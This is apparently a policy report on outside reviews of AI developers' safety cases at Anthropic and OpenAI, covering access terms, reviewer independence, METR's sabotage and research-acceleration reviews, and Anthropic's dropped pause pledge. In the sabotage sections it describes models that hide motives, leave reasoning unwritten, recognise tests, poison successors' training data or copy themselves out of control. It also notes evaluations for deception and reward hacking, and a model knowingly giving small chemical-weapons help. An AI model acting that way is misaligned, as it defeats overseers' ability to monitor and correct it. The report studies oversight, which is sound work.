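| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | — | Staff can share as with a colleague, with set exceptions | — | Narrow categories; METR can dispute them publicly | No veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about models subverting control | Four months | Employees whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest others | — | Confidential information, including evidence | Two reports |
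| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run; a second study awaits agreement | — | — | — | Confidential information | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment evaluations | Six weeks | Researchers who can provide context | None; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | Intellectual property and other non-public information | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
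| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | — | — | — | Confidential information | Findings as the work proceeds; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

A dash marks a term that the accounts by CNA, Infobae, Mowshowitz and ITPro leave out.

### Transluce's review of OpenAI's tests

Transluce's task bears most directly on whether evaluations work, because Transluce will examine the tests themselves. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it will study how well OpenAI's evaluations capture behaviours such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way its work is scored. OpenAI uses these evaluations after a model's main training, while it is shaping how the model behaves.

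For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that otherwise only OpenAI's employees can use. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected evaluations, safety case documents, and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and testing. They can also run some of their own tests.

The transcripts could be especially useful. If Transluce found deception in them that OpenAI's tests had failed to flag, that would be direct evidence of a weakness in the tests. Transluce could also check whether the tests misclassify honest mistakes as lies. It will be harder for Transluce to judge how much the tests cover, because OpenAI is providing only some of its evaluations, and a test that seems to be missing might be among those Transluce has not seen.

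Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI also has to approve the Transluce employees who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

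Transluce controls the text of its report, but it cannot publish results about internal-only models. If it tested a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI never released, and found that the evaluations had missed something, it could not publish that finding. The Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI's decisions, will still receive the full report.

Six weeks is also a short time to assess a whole set of evaluations. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would have access to more models and to information on how test results affect releases. Without that information, Transluce could show that a test was poor but not whether it had led OpenAI to a bad decision.

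### Did OpenAI give reviewers the access Altman promised?

Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that many AI safety researchers think the November terms fall far short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have very narrow scopes and only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

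Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but objected that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He also reported that METR had proposed a much broader survey of misalignment, and that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive".

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations currently have no standards, and that it expects to deepen the relationships and help establish good practice. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to the tools and models most important for testing its safety claims.

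The lack of standards is a good reason to begin with pilots, but OpenAI's terms still don't give reviewers access like an employee's. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Altman also made his promise without waiting for a standard, and by November OpenAI could look at Anthropic's agreement with METR. OpenAI's terms could still produce good reviews, because a team studying one training run does not need to see everything in the company. But reviewers limited to an agreed question are less likely to find out that they should have asked a different one.

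### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI made the dispute worse in early October when it dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed he was really dismissed for warning that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said the company told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Global News' *OpenAI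 fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers' letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing materials.

OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said there had been "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what their letter covered, and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. It said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

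OpenAI has not published the evidence for its accusation, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Even if the dismissals were justified, other employees do not know what the three did wrong, so they might now hesitate to answer a reviewer's questions. The right to interview staff helps reviewers little if staff are afraid to talk. OpenAI could reduce this problem by telling employees exactly what they may share, as Anthropic did by listing exceptions and allowing the rest.

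### Objections to Anthropic's arrangement

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of established practice. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. But John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the agreement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

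Krell is right that METR cannot read everything, but a small team can learn a lot from a random sample. If one internal record in a hundred contained a serious problem, a team that read 50 at random would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one. If it read 200, the chance would rise to 87%. Sampling works only if the team chooses the sample and knows which records exist. It is also much less likely to catch a single rare failure, which might be the one that matters most.

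Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds model architecture from the evaluators because they may also work for other companies, although it says it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. It also reports that the six evaluators cannot discuss what they see even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This restriction protects Anthropic's secrets but prevents METR's other experts from checking the team's reasoning.

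METR also has less power than bank examiners, because it is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank cannot dismiss the examiners its regulator sends. CNA reports that experts worry about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own.

### AEF-1 and conflicts of interest

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has tried to define what makes an evaluation independent. Its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations, including rules on conflicts of interest. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, so that readers can judge how much those conditions may have influenced the findings.

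In September, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter calls for embedded evaluators to have full editorial control. It says frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find. It also asks companies to embed several organisations and let them report where they disagree.

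Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 makes compromised evaluations look independent. He says its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose ownership by a competitor of the company they are evaluating, but the standard does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. He also thinks the standard is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, and that it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

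The Forum could fix several of these problems with stricter disclosure rules. Anthropic's policy already excludes reviewers with family ties to its staff, though not friends or former colleagues. Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator who publishes a harsh report may worry that the company won't invite them back. Disclosure cannot remove this worry, because it exists whenever a company chooses its own reviewers. METR, for example, does most of its evaluations in partnership with developers and would lose much of its work if they stopped cooperating.

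### Who should choose and pay the reviewer?

The best evidence on this question comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on this system. The researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group went on choosing and paying their auditors as usual. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

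Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

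The experiment shows that better rules for auditors can reduce harm as well as improve reports. The researchers changed how auditors were chosen, who paid them and how their accuracy was checked all at once, so the experiment does not show which change made the difference. Transluce refused payment from OpenAI, but this matches only part of the treatment. OpenAI still chose Transluce, and Transluce needs OpenAI's agreement to return in 2027.

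AI companies could copy more of the Gujarat scheme. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have them pay into a common fund for outside assessments, starting with money from the Frontier Model Forum's founding members. This would weaken the link between a company and its reviewer, although an industry body might still favour reviewers who were easy to work with. An independent body could assign the reviewers instead. Checking accuracy would be harder, because nobody can measure whether a model's risk is "very low" the way engineers in Gujarat could remeasure a chimney. The closest substitute would be to give two teams the same evidence and compare their conclusions.

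There are also too few qualified reviewers for random assignment to work as it did in Gujarat. The Frontier Model Forum noted in 2025 that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models, and METR alone now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Stricter rules on conflicts of interest would at first shrink the pool further. A common fund might enlarge it over time by paying for new organisations to gain experience before any developer invites them in.

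## What have outside reviewers found, and what did developers change?

A reviewer can disagree with a developer's safety argument at six points. The developer may have overlooked a threat, chosen a test that does not measure the threat it was meant to, or done too little to draw out the model's best performance. It may have set the threshold in the wrong place, or inferred more from the results than they support. Even if all of this is sound, the developer may make a bad final decision about safeguards or release.

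How a developer can resolve a reviewer's objection depends on what the objection is about. If the developer elicited the model poorly, it can rerun the test, but if it left out a threat, it can't resolve the objection with any score on its existing tests. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk arguments since 2025. Its main objection first concerned the inferences Anthropic drew, then a threat Anthropic left out, and most recently whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold.

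### Inferences about sabotage

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage, which it defined as harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that later contribute to a catastrophe. The company considered nine routes to such an outcome, including a model poisoning its successors' training data or copying itself out of the company's control. It concluded that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk. It based this conclusion on three general claims about Opus 4: the model was unreliable on complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

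METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on the unredacted report, sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests (which look for unintended goals), and a draft review by an internal Anthropic team. The reviewers also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that it had not trained the model in a way that would silently lower its scores. To check Anthropic's answers, they asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers. They had interviewed only one by publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

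METR agreed that Opus 4 added little risk on any of the nine routes. It objected mainly to Anthropic's reasoning about hidden motives. Anthropic thought Opus 4 was very unlikely to be hiding a motive, because the model would have had to work out how to hide it without any written reasoning that staff could monitor. METR replied that concealment might be simple enough to need no written reasoning. Training could teach a model to leave certain thoughts unwritten, or to recognise a test without mentioning it. Good behaviour in the alignment tests would then be weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed.

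METR graded these objections "significant", meaning they added real uncertainty to a claim but left the overall conclusion standing. It had no "critical" objections, which would have put the conclusion in doubt. One minor objection concerned elicitation. METR thought a very expensive setup, such as taking the consensus of 1,000 attempts, might make Opus 4 reliable on many hour-long software tasks. It did not think this made the model dangerous, since the setup would be impractical and hour-long tasks were still far below what sabotage would require. METR also thought Anthropic overstated its success in finding planted faults, because those faults were broad and easy to trigger, while a real one might be subtle.

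METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not all the reasons for it. It relied partly on its own experience with earlier models and on the limited abilities of Opus 4, and those grounds weaken as models improve. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of around eleven or twelve hours, so Anthropic could no longer get much reassurance from the claim that its model failed at tasks longer than tens of minutes. Anthropic would have to rely more on the arguments that METR had found weaker.

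The review also led Anthropic to correct a factual claim. METR asked how much training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, for instance by penalising it for mentioning bad behaviour. Such pressure can teach a model to leave bad behaviour out of its reasoning while still engaging in it. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, it investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It later published information about the problem in the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card.

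At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also told readers what kinds of information it had redacted about the differences between models. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 and 3. Some of those 12 were new, so more than half of the original issues were no longer listed. Anthropic made all of these changes to its written case. METR also advised the company to avoid unnecessary training pressure on model reasoning, and was encouraged by the steps Anthropic proposed.

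Anthropic made a similar case for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that the company considered the risk low but not negligible. But its new tests had found the model knowingly giving small amounts of help with chemical weapons in some settings where it operated a computer. These findings are compatible because Anthropic mainly assessed what the model might do without a malicious user. Assessing the risk of misuse would require a different assessment.

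METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the 11 February version of this case, and METR also reviewed a revised version that Anthropic shared on 3 March. The reviewers saw unredacted text and other materials both times. For both versions, they found the evidence generally clear but thought that more analysis would help in some places. When METR (2026) published the reviews on 12 March, it expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revised text.

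### A missing threat

METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had rated this risk "low". METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating.

METR thought that a survey about how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing, and the coarseness of the questions, and its earlier research had shown how difficult it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. For example, if 20 employees answered a survey and none thought that a model could replace a researcher, the share of a large company's staff who thought so could still be as high as 14%. And if people can answer only that a model does or does not replace a researcher, someone whose work now goes twice as fast has to answer that it doesn't.

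METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had considered what would happen if AI fully automated research, but missed the possibility that AI could speed research up substantially before then. Suppose a company normally takes a year to develop its next generation of models, and AI assistance cuts this to six months. People would still be in charge of the research, but the company would have half as long to prepare safeguards. A test of whether a model can replace a scientist would not detect this speedup.

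METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) accounts for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR still criticised the survey and the missing threat, so the planned changes evidently resolved neither objection. Both versions of the review covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models. By the time they appeared, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the company's own argument did not cover either.

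METR's Frontier Risk Report, also published in May, partly avoids this problem by assessing companies instead of single models. METR (2025) had announced a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each participating company and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-generated summary, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot. It examined the risk from AI agents the companies were using internally, including risks that arise before a model's release. Reviewing several companies at once also makes it easier to notice when one has overlooked a danger that the others take seriously. But the pilot, too, left out some threats, such as AI systems undermining human control indirectly.

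### The choice of tests

A reviewer can help a developer choose better tests if it gives advice early enough. METR did this for gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI made public. METR's list of its work includes recommendations for the experiments OpenAI ran under its Preparedness Framework, along with OpenAI's follow-up. Early advice is particularly useful for an open-weight model because a developer cannot take the weights back if it later discovers that a test was too weak.

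Reviewers with no special access can also criticise the choice of tests. Epoch AI, a research institute, examined the biological risk evaluations in developers' model cards. Benchmarks with fixed questions and automatic grading made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI saw some value in these benchmarks because they were the only evaluations that readers could easily compare across companies or interpret clearly. But in the laboratory trial by Active Site, people got much less help from AI than results on written questions had suggested, so the evaluations that readers can check most easily may be the least informative about practical danger.

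SecureBio's review of the biological and chemical chapter in Anthropic's August Risk Report has to address a gap in the company's classifiers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, explains that Anthropic disclosed the gap, which had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The company also raised its rating of the risk from known weapons, though to no higher than "low". The gap shows why a reviewer should test safeguards as well as read about them. A reviewer who assumed the classifiers worked as described could have found no fault with Anthropic's reasoning and still underestimated the risk.

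SecureBio is well qualified for the task, but it also created the Virology Capabilities Test, which Epoch AI found to be one of the three most common biology benchmarks. If Anthropic's argument relies on that test, SecureBio will be judging evidence from its own test. A second reviewer with no stake in it would help.

Britain's AI Security Institute has done a narrower kind of review. It gave OpenAI a measurement of GPT-6 Astra's attacks on simulated targets, not a judgment of the company's whole safety argument. The result alone therefore doesn't show whether the institute would have decided against releasing the model.

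METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is another case in which a reviewer accepted a conclusion with little support from the relevant test. METR placed the model below OpenAI's Critical threshold even though its own main measurement had failed, and someone who read only the conclusion would not know this.

### Is Anthropic developing AI twice as fast?

METR had found that the February report left out the threat of AI accelerating Anthropic's research. By August 2026, Anthropic was estimating that acceleration, and the dispute was now about whether AI had doubled the company's pace of progress. Under Anthropic's policy, a doubling can make an outside review compulsory.

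In its public report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speedup from AI but put it at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

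The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but did not indicate how close that estimate was to the threshold. Only someone who had seen both versions could have noticed the omission.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Because that threshold is meant to be crossed before models become dangerous, Anthropic could be right that the risk was low and still be wrong about which of its own rules applied.

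To find out how fast Anthropic was moving, METR's staff spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, examining its internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the results. They began with an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They compared how fast Anthropic's models had risen on this index before and after October 2025. If *r*₀ is the rate before that date and *r*₁ the rate after it, the acceleration is

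*r*₁ / *r*₀

METR estimates an acceleration of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An acceleration of 1.9 would mean, for example, that an index that used to rise by 10 points a year now rises by 19.

The team then looked for causes of the acceleration. Its sources included about 15 interviews, staff surveys, records of computing power and code, and Anthropic's own analyses, according to METR's list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought AI assistance probably explained most of the current speedup, although other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that AI's share was estimated at about 80%, a figure METR considered very uncertain.

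Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work. Those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. People had answered them with little effort, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. If AI makes half of a project 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 0.54, of the original time, making it only about 1.8 times as fast.

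The published estimates of Anthropic's acceleration come from different data, so they are not direct replications of one another:

| Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|
| At least 1.5 | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 1.7 | Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| 1.97 | METR's calculation from one indicator in the private August report |
| 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | The benchmark index, including newer unreleased models |
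| About 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) | METR's overall judgement of progress on well-specified tasks |

METR's overall range is wider than the statistical interval because the index may be misleading. It emphasises tasks with answers that are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly at other work. The earlier rate may also have been unusually low. In the example above, if a normal year would have brought 13 points instead of 10, the acceleration would be about 1.5 instead of 1.9. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and that the index sometimes understated gains in real-world effects.

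METR also looked for bottlenecks that might slow progress over the next 12 months, such as shortages of data or computing power. It found no evidence of significant ones, but it was not confident about this because its view of particular bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Team members also disagreed with one another, though most of those who worked on the project thought that progress had roughly doubled.

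The estimate does not settle whether Anthropic crossed the threshold, because a doubling is well within its range but so is a much smaller increase. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the team's review. Mowshowitz quotes her as thinking, based on the report and Anthropic's policy, that the threshold "has already been crossed". A developer that sets its threshold at a doubling also needs to say how sure it must be that one has occurred. A developer that waits until the whole confidence interval is above two could miss a real doubling for months. If a plausible doubling is enough, Anthropic should probably have acted by July.

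Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but found it hard to say exactly how much. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stood against its policy, along with new safety and security measures.

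### What readers can and cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drove the speedup would be commercially harmful and would give rivals "a roadmap". The safety argument for the redactions is reasonable, because publishing a way to accelerate AI research could increase the danger that METR was investigating. But commercial secrecy would justify the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell which mattered more.

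METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of important evidence, showing what it could and could not discuss. METR concluded that the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal. The redacted evidence often had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them, so another honest and competent team might have reached a different answer.

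Readers can check the comparison of growth rates more easily than the explanation for it. The public report includes index scores for some unreleased models, so readers can see whether the trend steepened. As Mowshowitz points out, the scores of the public models alone could also mean that Anthropic made one large jump with Claude Mythos and then returned to its old pace. The newer unreleased models make that less likely. But outsiders cannot run those models to confirm their scores, and they cannot inspect the analysis of bottlenecks, which Anthropic redacted.

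Public data can support rough estimates, but these depend heavily on assumptions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code and that the new code is no more verbose. Some of his colleagues disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion. Greater output per researcher is also not the same as faster progress in the models, so the estimate only weakly supports METR's later finding.

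One reason to trust METR's judgement is that the finding went against its expectations. Before seeing the evidence, its team thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress depends on growth in computing power. A review by another team with the same access would be a stronger check. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could at least put the full evidence before people the company did not choose.

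In 2025, METR thought that Anthropic's redactions to the first sabotage report were small and justified, and only a few affected its assessment. But the question in 2026 was how Anthropic makes progress, so the best evidence was also among the company's most valuable trade secrets. As reviews focus more on automated research, they may become harder for the public to check, even if developers give reviewers more access.

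### How often did a review change anything?

Reviews have most often changed developers' written arguments. The table lists the main points in dispute and what the developer did afterwards.

| Material reviewed | Main point in dispute | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report | Inference from alignment tests | Corrected its account of training pressure and added information |
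| Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | Amount of analysis | Prepared a revised report |
| Anthropic's February 2026 section on automated research | Threat considered and value of the survey | Planned revisions |
| Anthropic's August 2026 section on automated research | Whether it had crossed the threshold | Promised its own analysis and new safety measures |
| OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss | Design of the experiments | Followed up on the recommendations |

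In three of the four Anthropic cases, the company revised its text or planned to. The strongest evidence that METR caused a change is from 2025, when Anthropic corrected its account of training pressure after METR asked about it. The evidence is weaker for Anthropic's new attention to acceleration. In May, METR had criticised Anthropic for not addressing the subject, but McCandlish said that Anthropic began the work with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

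There are fewer known changes to tests and safeguards. The work on gpt-oss is the clearest attempt to improve a test. Outside exercises have also found weaknesses in monitoring systems, and Anthropic has fixed some of them, according to METR (2026). None of the reviews in the table is known to have stopped or delayed a release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but cited its own tests.

This does not necessarily mean that developers ignore reviewers. METR agreed with Anthropic in 2025, and again in its November 2026 review, that the risk was low, so it gave the company little reason to withdraw a model. Reviewers' influence would be easier to judge if one advised against a release that the developer wanted to make.

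Outside reviews can also come too late to inform decisions about the models they cover. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, and METR published its review of the sabotage report in late October. The review of the July 2026 models appeared almost four months after the date it covered. By then, The Indian Express reports, Anthropic had finished training newer models in August or September and again in September or October. A late review can still improve the next decision, but a developer that wants advice on the current one has to ask earlier. OpenAI did so with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR completed an evaluation and a risk assessment before the model's release.

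Reviewers may also have prompted changes that nobody published. A developer might fix a test after a phone call, or add a safeguard before the reviewer writes anything down. METR has shown some of what changed by publishing separate reviews of the original and revised versions of Anthropic's reports, with appendices on the differences. Developers could also publish the reviewer's recommendations and state which they adopted, which they rejected and why.

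## What happens when a developer departs from its framework or rewrites it?

A developer that finds a rule in its own framework inconvenient can ignore the rule or change it. It can also follow a poor rule exactly without making anyone safer. Sociologists call such gaps between rules, practice and results decoupling.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many formal policies because governments, funders and the public expect them, whether or not the policies help anyone do the work. Following all of them strictly would often interfere with that work, so managers keep the policies and let staff carry on much as before. Managers also avoid close inspection, which might expose the gap between policy and practice. A school system, one of their main examples, may check carefully that its teachers hold the right certificates but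 seldom look at what happens in their lessons.

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished policy-practice decoupling, which is ignoring a policy, from means-ends decoupling, which is following a policy that does not serve its goal. They thought the second kind was becoming more common because audits and demands for transparency make it harder to ignore a policy outright.

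Outsiders can spot a broken promise to test much more easily than a test that doesn't work. If a developer promises to test every new model for biological risks and then releases one untested, anyone can compare the promise with the release. But a developer that runs the promised test every time will appear to have a perfect record, even if the test cannot tell dangerous models from safe ones.

### Evidence from factories

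After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people, the chemical industry tried something similar to AI safety frameworks. In the late 1980s the main American trade association made its members adopt Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, plant safety and dealings with neighbours. No outside body checked whether members followed the codes, and the association did not punish those that fell short.

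Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the toxic emissions figures that American plants must report to the government, covering about 3,600 plants and 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. After comparing each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business, they found that members of the programme improved more slowly than other companies. Dirtier companies had also been more likely to join, which fits the suspicion that some were more interested in the programme's reputation than in following its rules.

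Companies were not assigned to Responsible Care at random, so members might have done even worse without it. The programme might also have pushed non-members to improve, which would hide some of its benefit. But the study shows that the public could learn little from a company's membership about whether it was cleaning up.

ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, requires a company to set its own goals, assign responsibility for them, keep records and correct failures. An outside auditor certifies that the company has such a system, but the standard sets no limit on emissions. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash examined more than 3,000 American facilities with significant air pollution. They found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones did, even after controlling for each facility's past emissions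 and compliance, and for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to seek certification.

The most obvious difference between the programmes is outside auditing, but they also covered different industries and companies, so two studies cannot establish that auditing made the difference. The ISO result is still evidence that a procedure a company writes for itself can have an effect. AI developers' frameworks resemble ISO 14001 in that the company sets its own goals, but most of them have had no more outside checking than Responsible Care.

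### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic called its policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 removed that language. The most detailed account of the change is *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

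| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Implied pause, with an exception | No pledge to pause |
| Protecting model weights from state-level thieves | Required at a higher level of danger | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Next threshold for AI research | A model could do the job of an entry-level remote researcher | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
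| Written case at that threshold | Anthropic must show how it has made the risks acceptable | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Plans for future safeguards | Escalating safety levels | Public roadmap of non-binding goals |

Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor whose safeguards were more effective, if it could do so at a similar cost.

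The old pledge always had an exception. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing toward an imminent catastrophe. The second version greatly widened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case, it would also press the US government to act.

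The biggest change in 2026 was to what Anthropic must do by default. If no rival protected its weights against foreign intelligence services, the second version would still have required Anthropic to protect its own at the relevant threshold or openly invoke the exception. Version 3.0 lets Anthropic go without this protection until its rivals adopt it or Anthropic has a clear lead.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has defended it on several grounds. One is Anthropic's argument that if it paused alone, less careful companies could take the lead and Anthropic would be less able to do safety research. Another is that some of the old plan's protections were not achievable. He says nobody can currently meet the highest security standard under discussion, which is one level above the one Anthropic turned into a recommendation.

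He also argues that the old policy gave Anthropic's staff a reason to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because the company would otherwise have faced very expensive safeguards or a pause. A company that can admit to a high risk without having to stop may give the public a more honest estimate.

Karnofsky also says he always expected the policy to change fundamentally, and argues that its main purpose was to prepare the way for regulation. Political support for slowing AI has been weaker than he hoped. He accepts that the biggest change in the new version concerns the pause, and that Anthropic is responsible for letting people think its commitments were binding.

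Critics reply that people relied on the impression that the policy was a firm commitment. Some say that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them it was, and that others chose jobs partly because of it. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, so a company that drops the promise for that reason was never really constrained by it. Williams and Freund add that a real pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and that a report in which Anthropic admits a risk is unacceptable but releases the model anyway will not have the same effect.

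Williams and Freund also fear that other companies will treat the change as permission to weaken their own frameworks without adopting Anthropic's risk reports. They argue that if this is a collective action problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for the regulation that would solve it. Karnofsky answers that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely".

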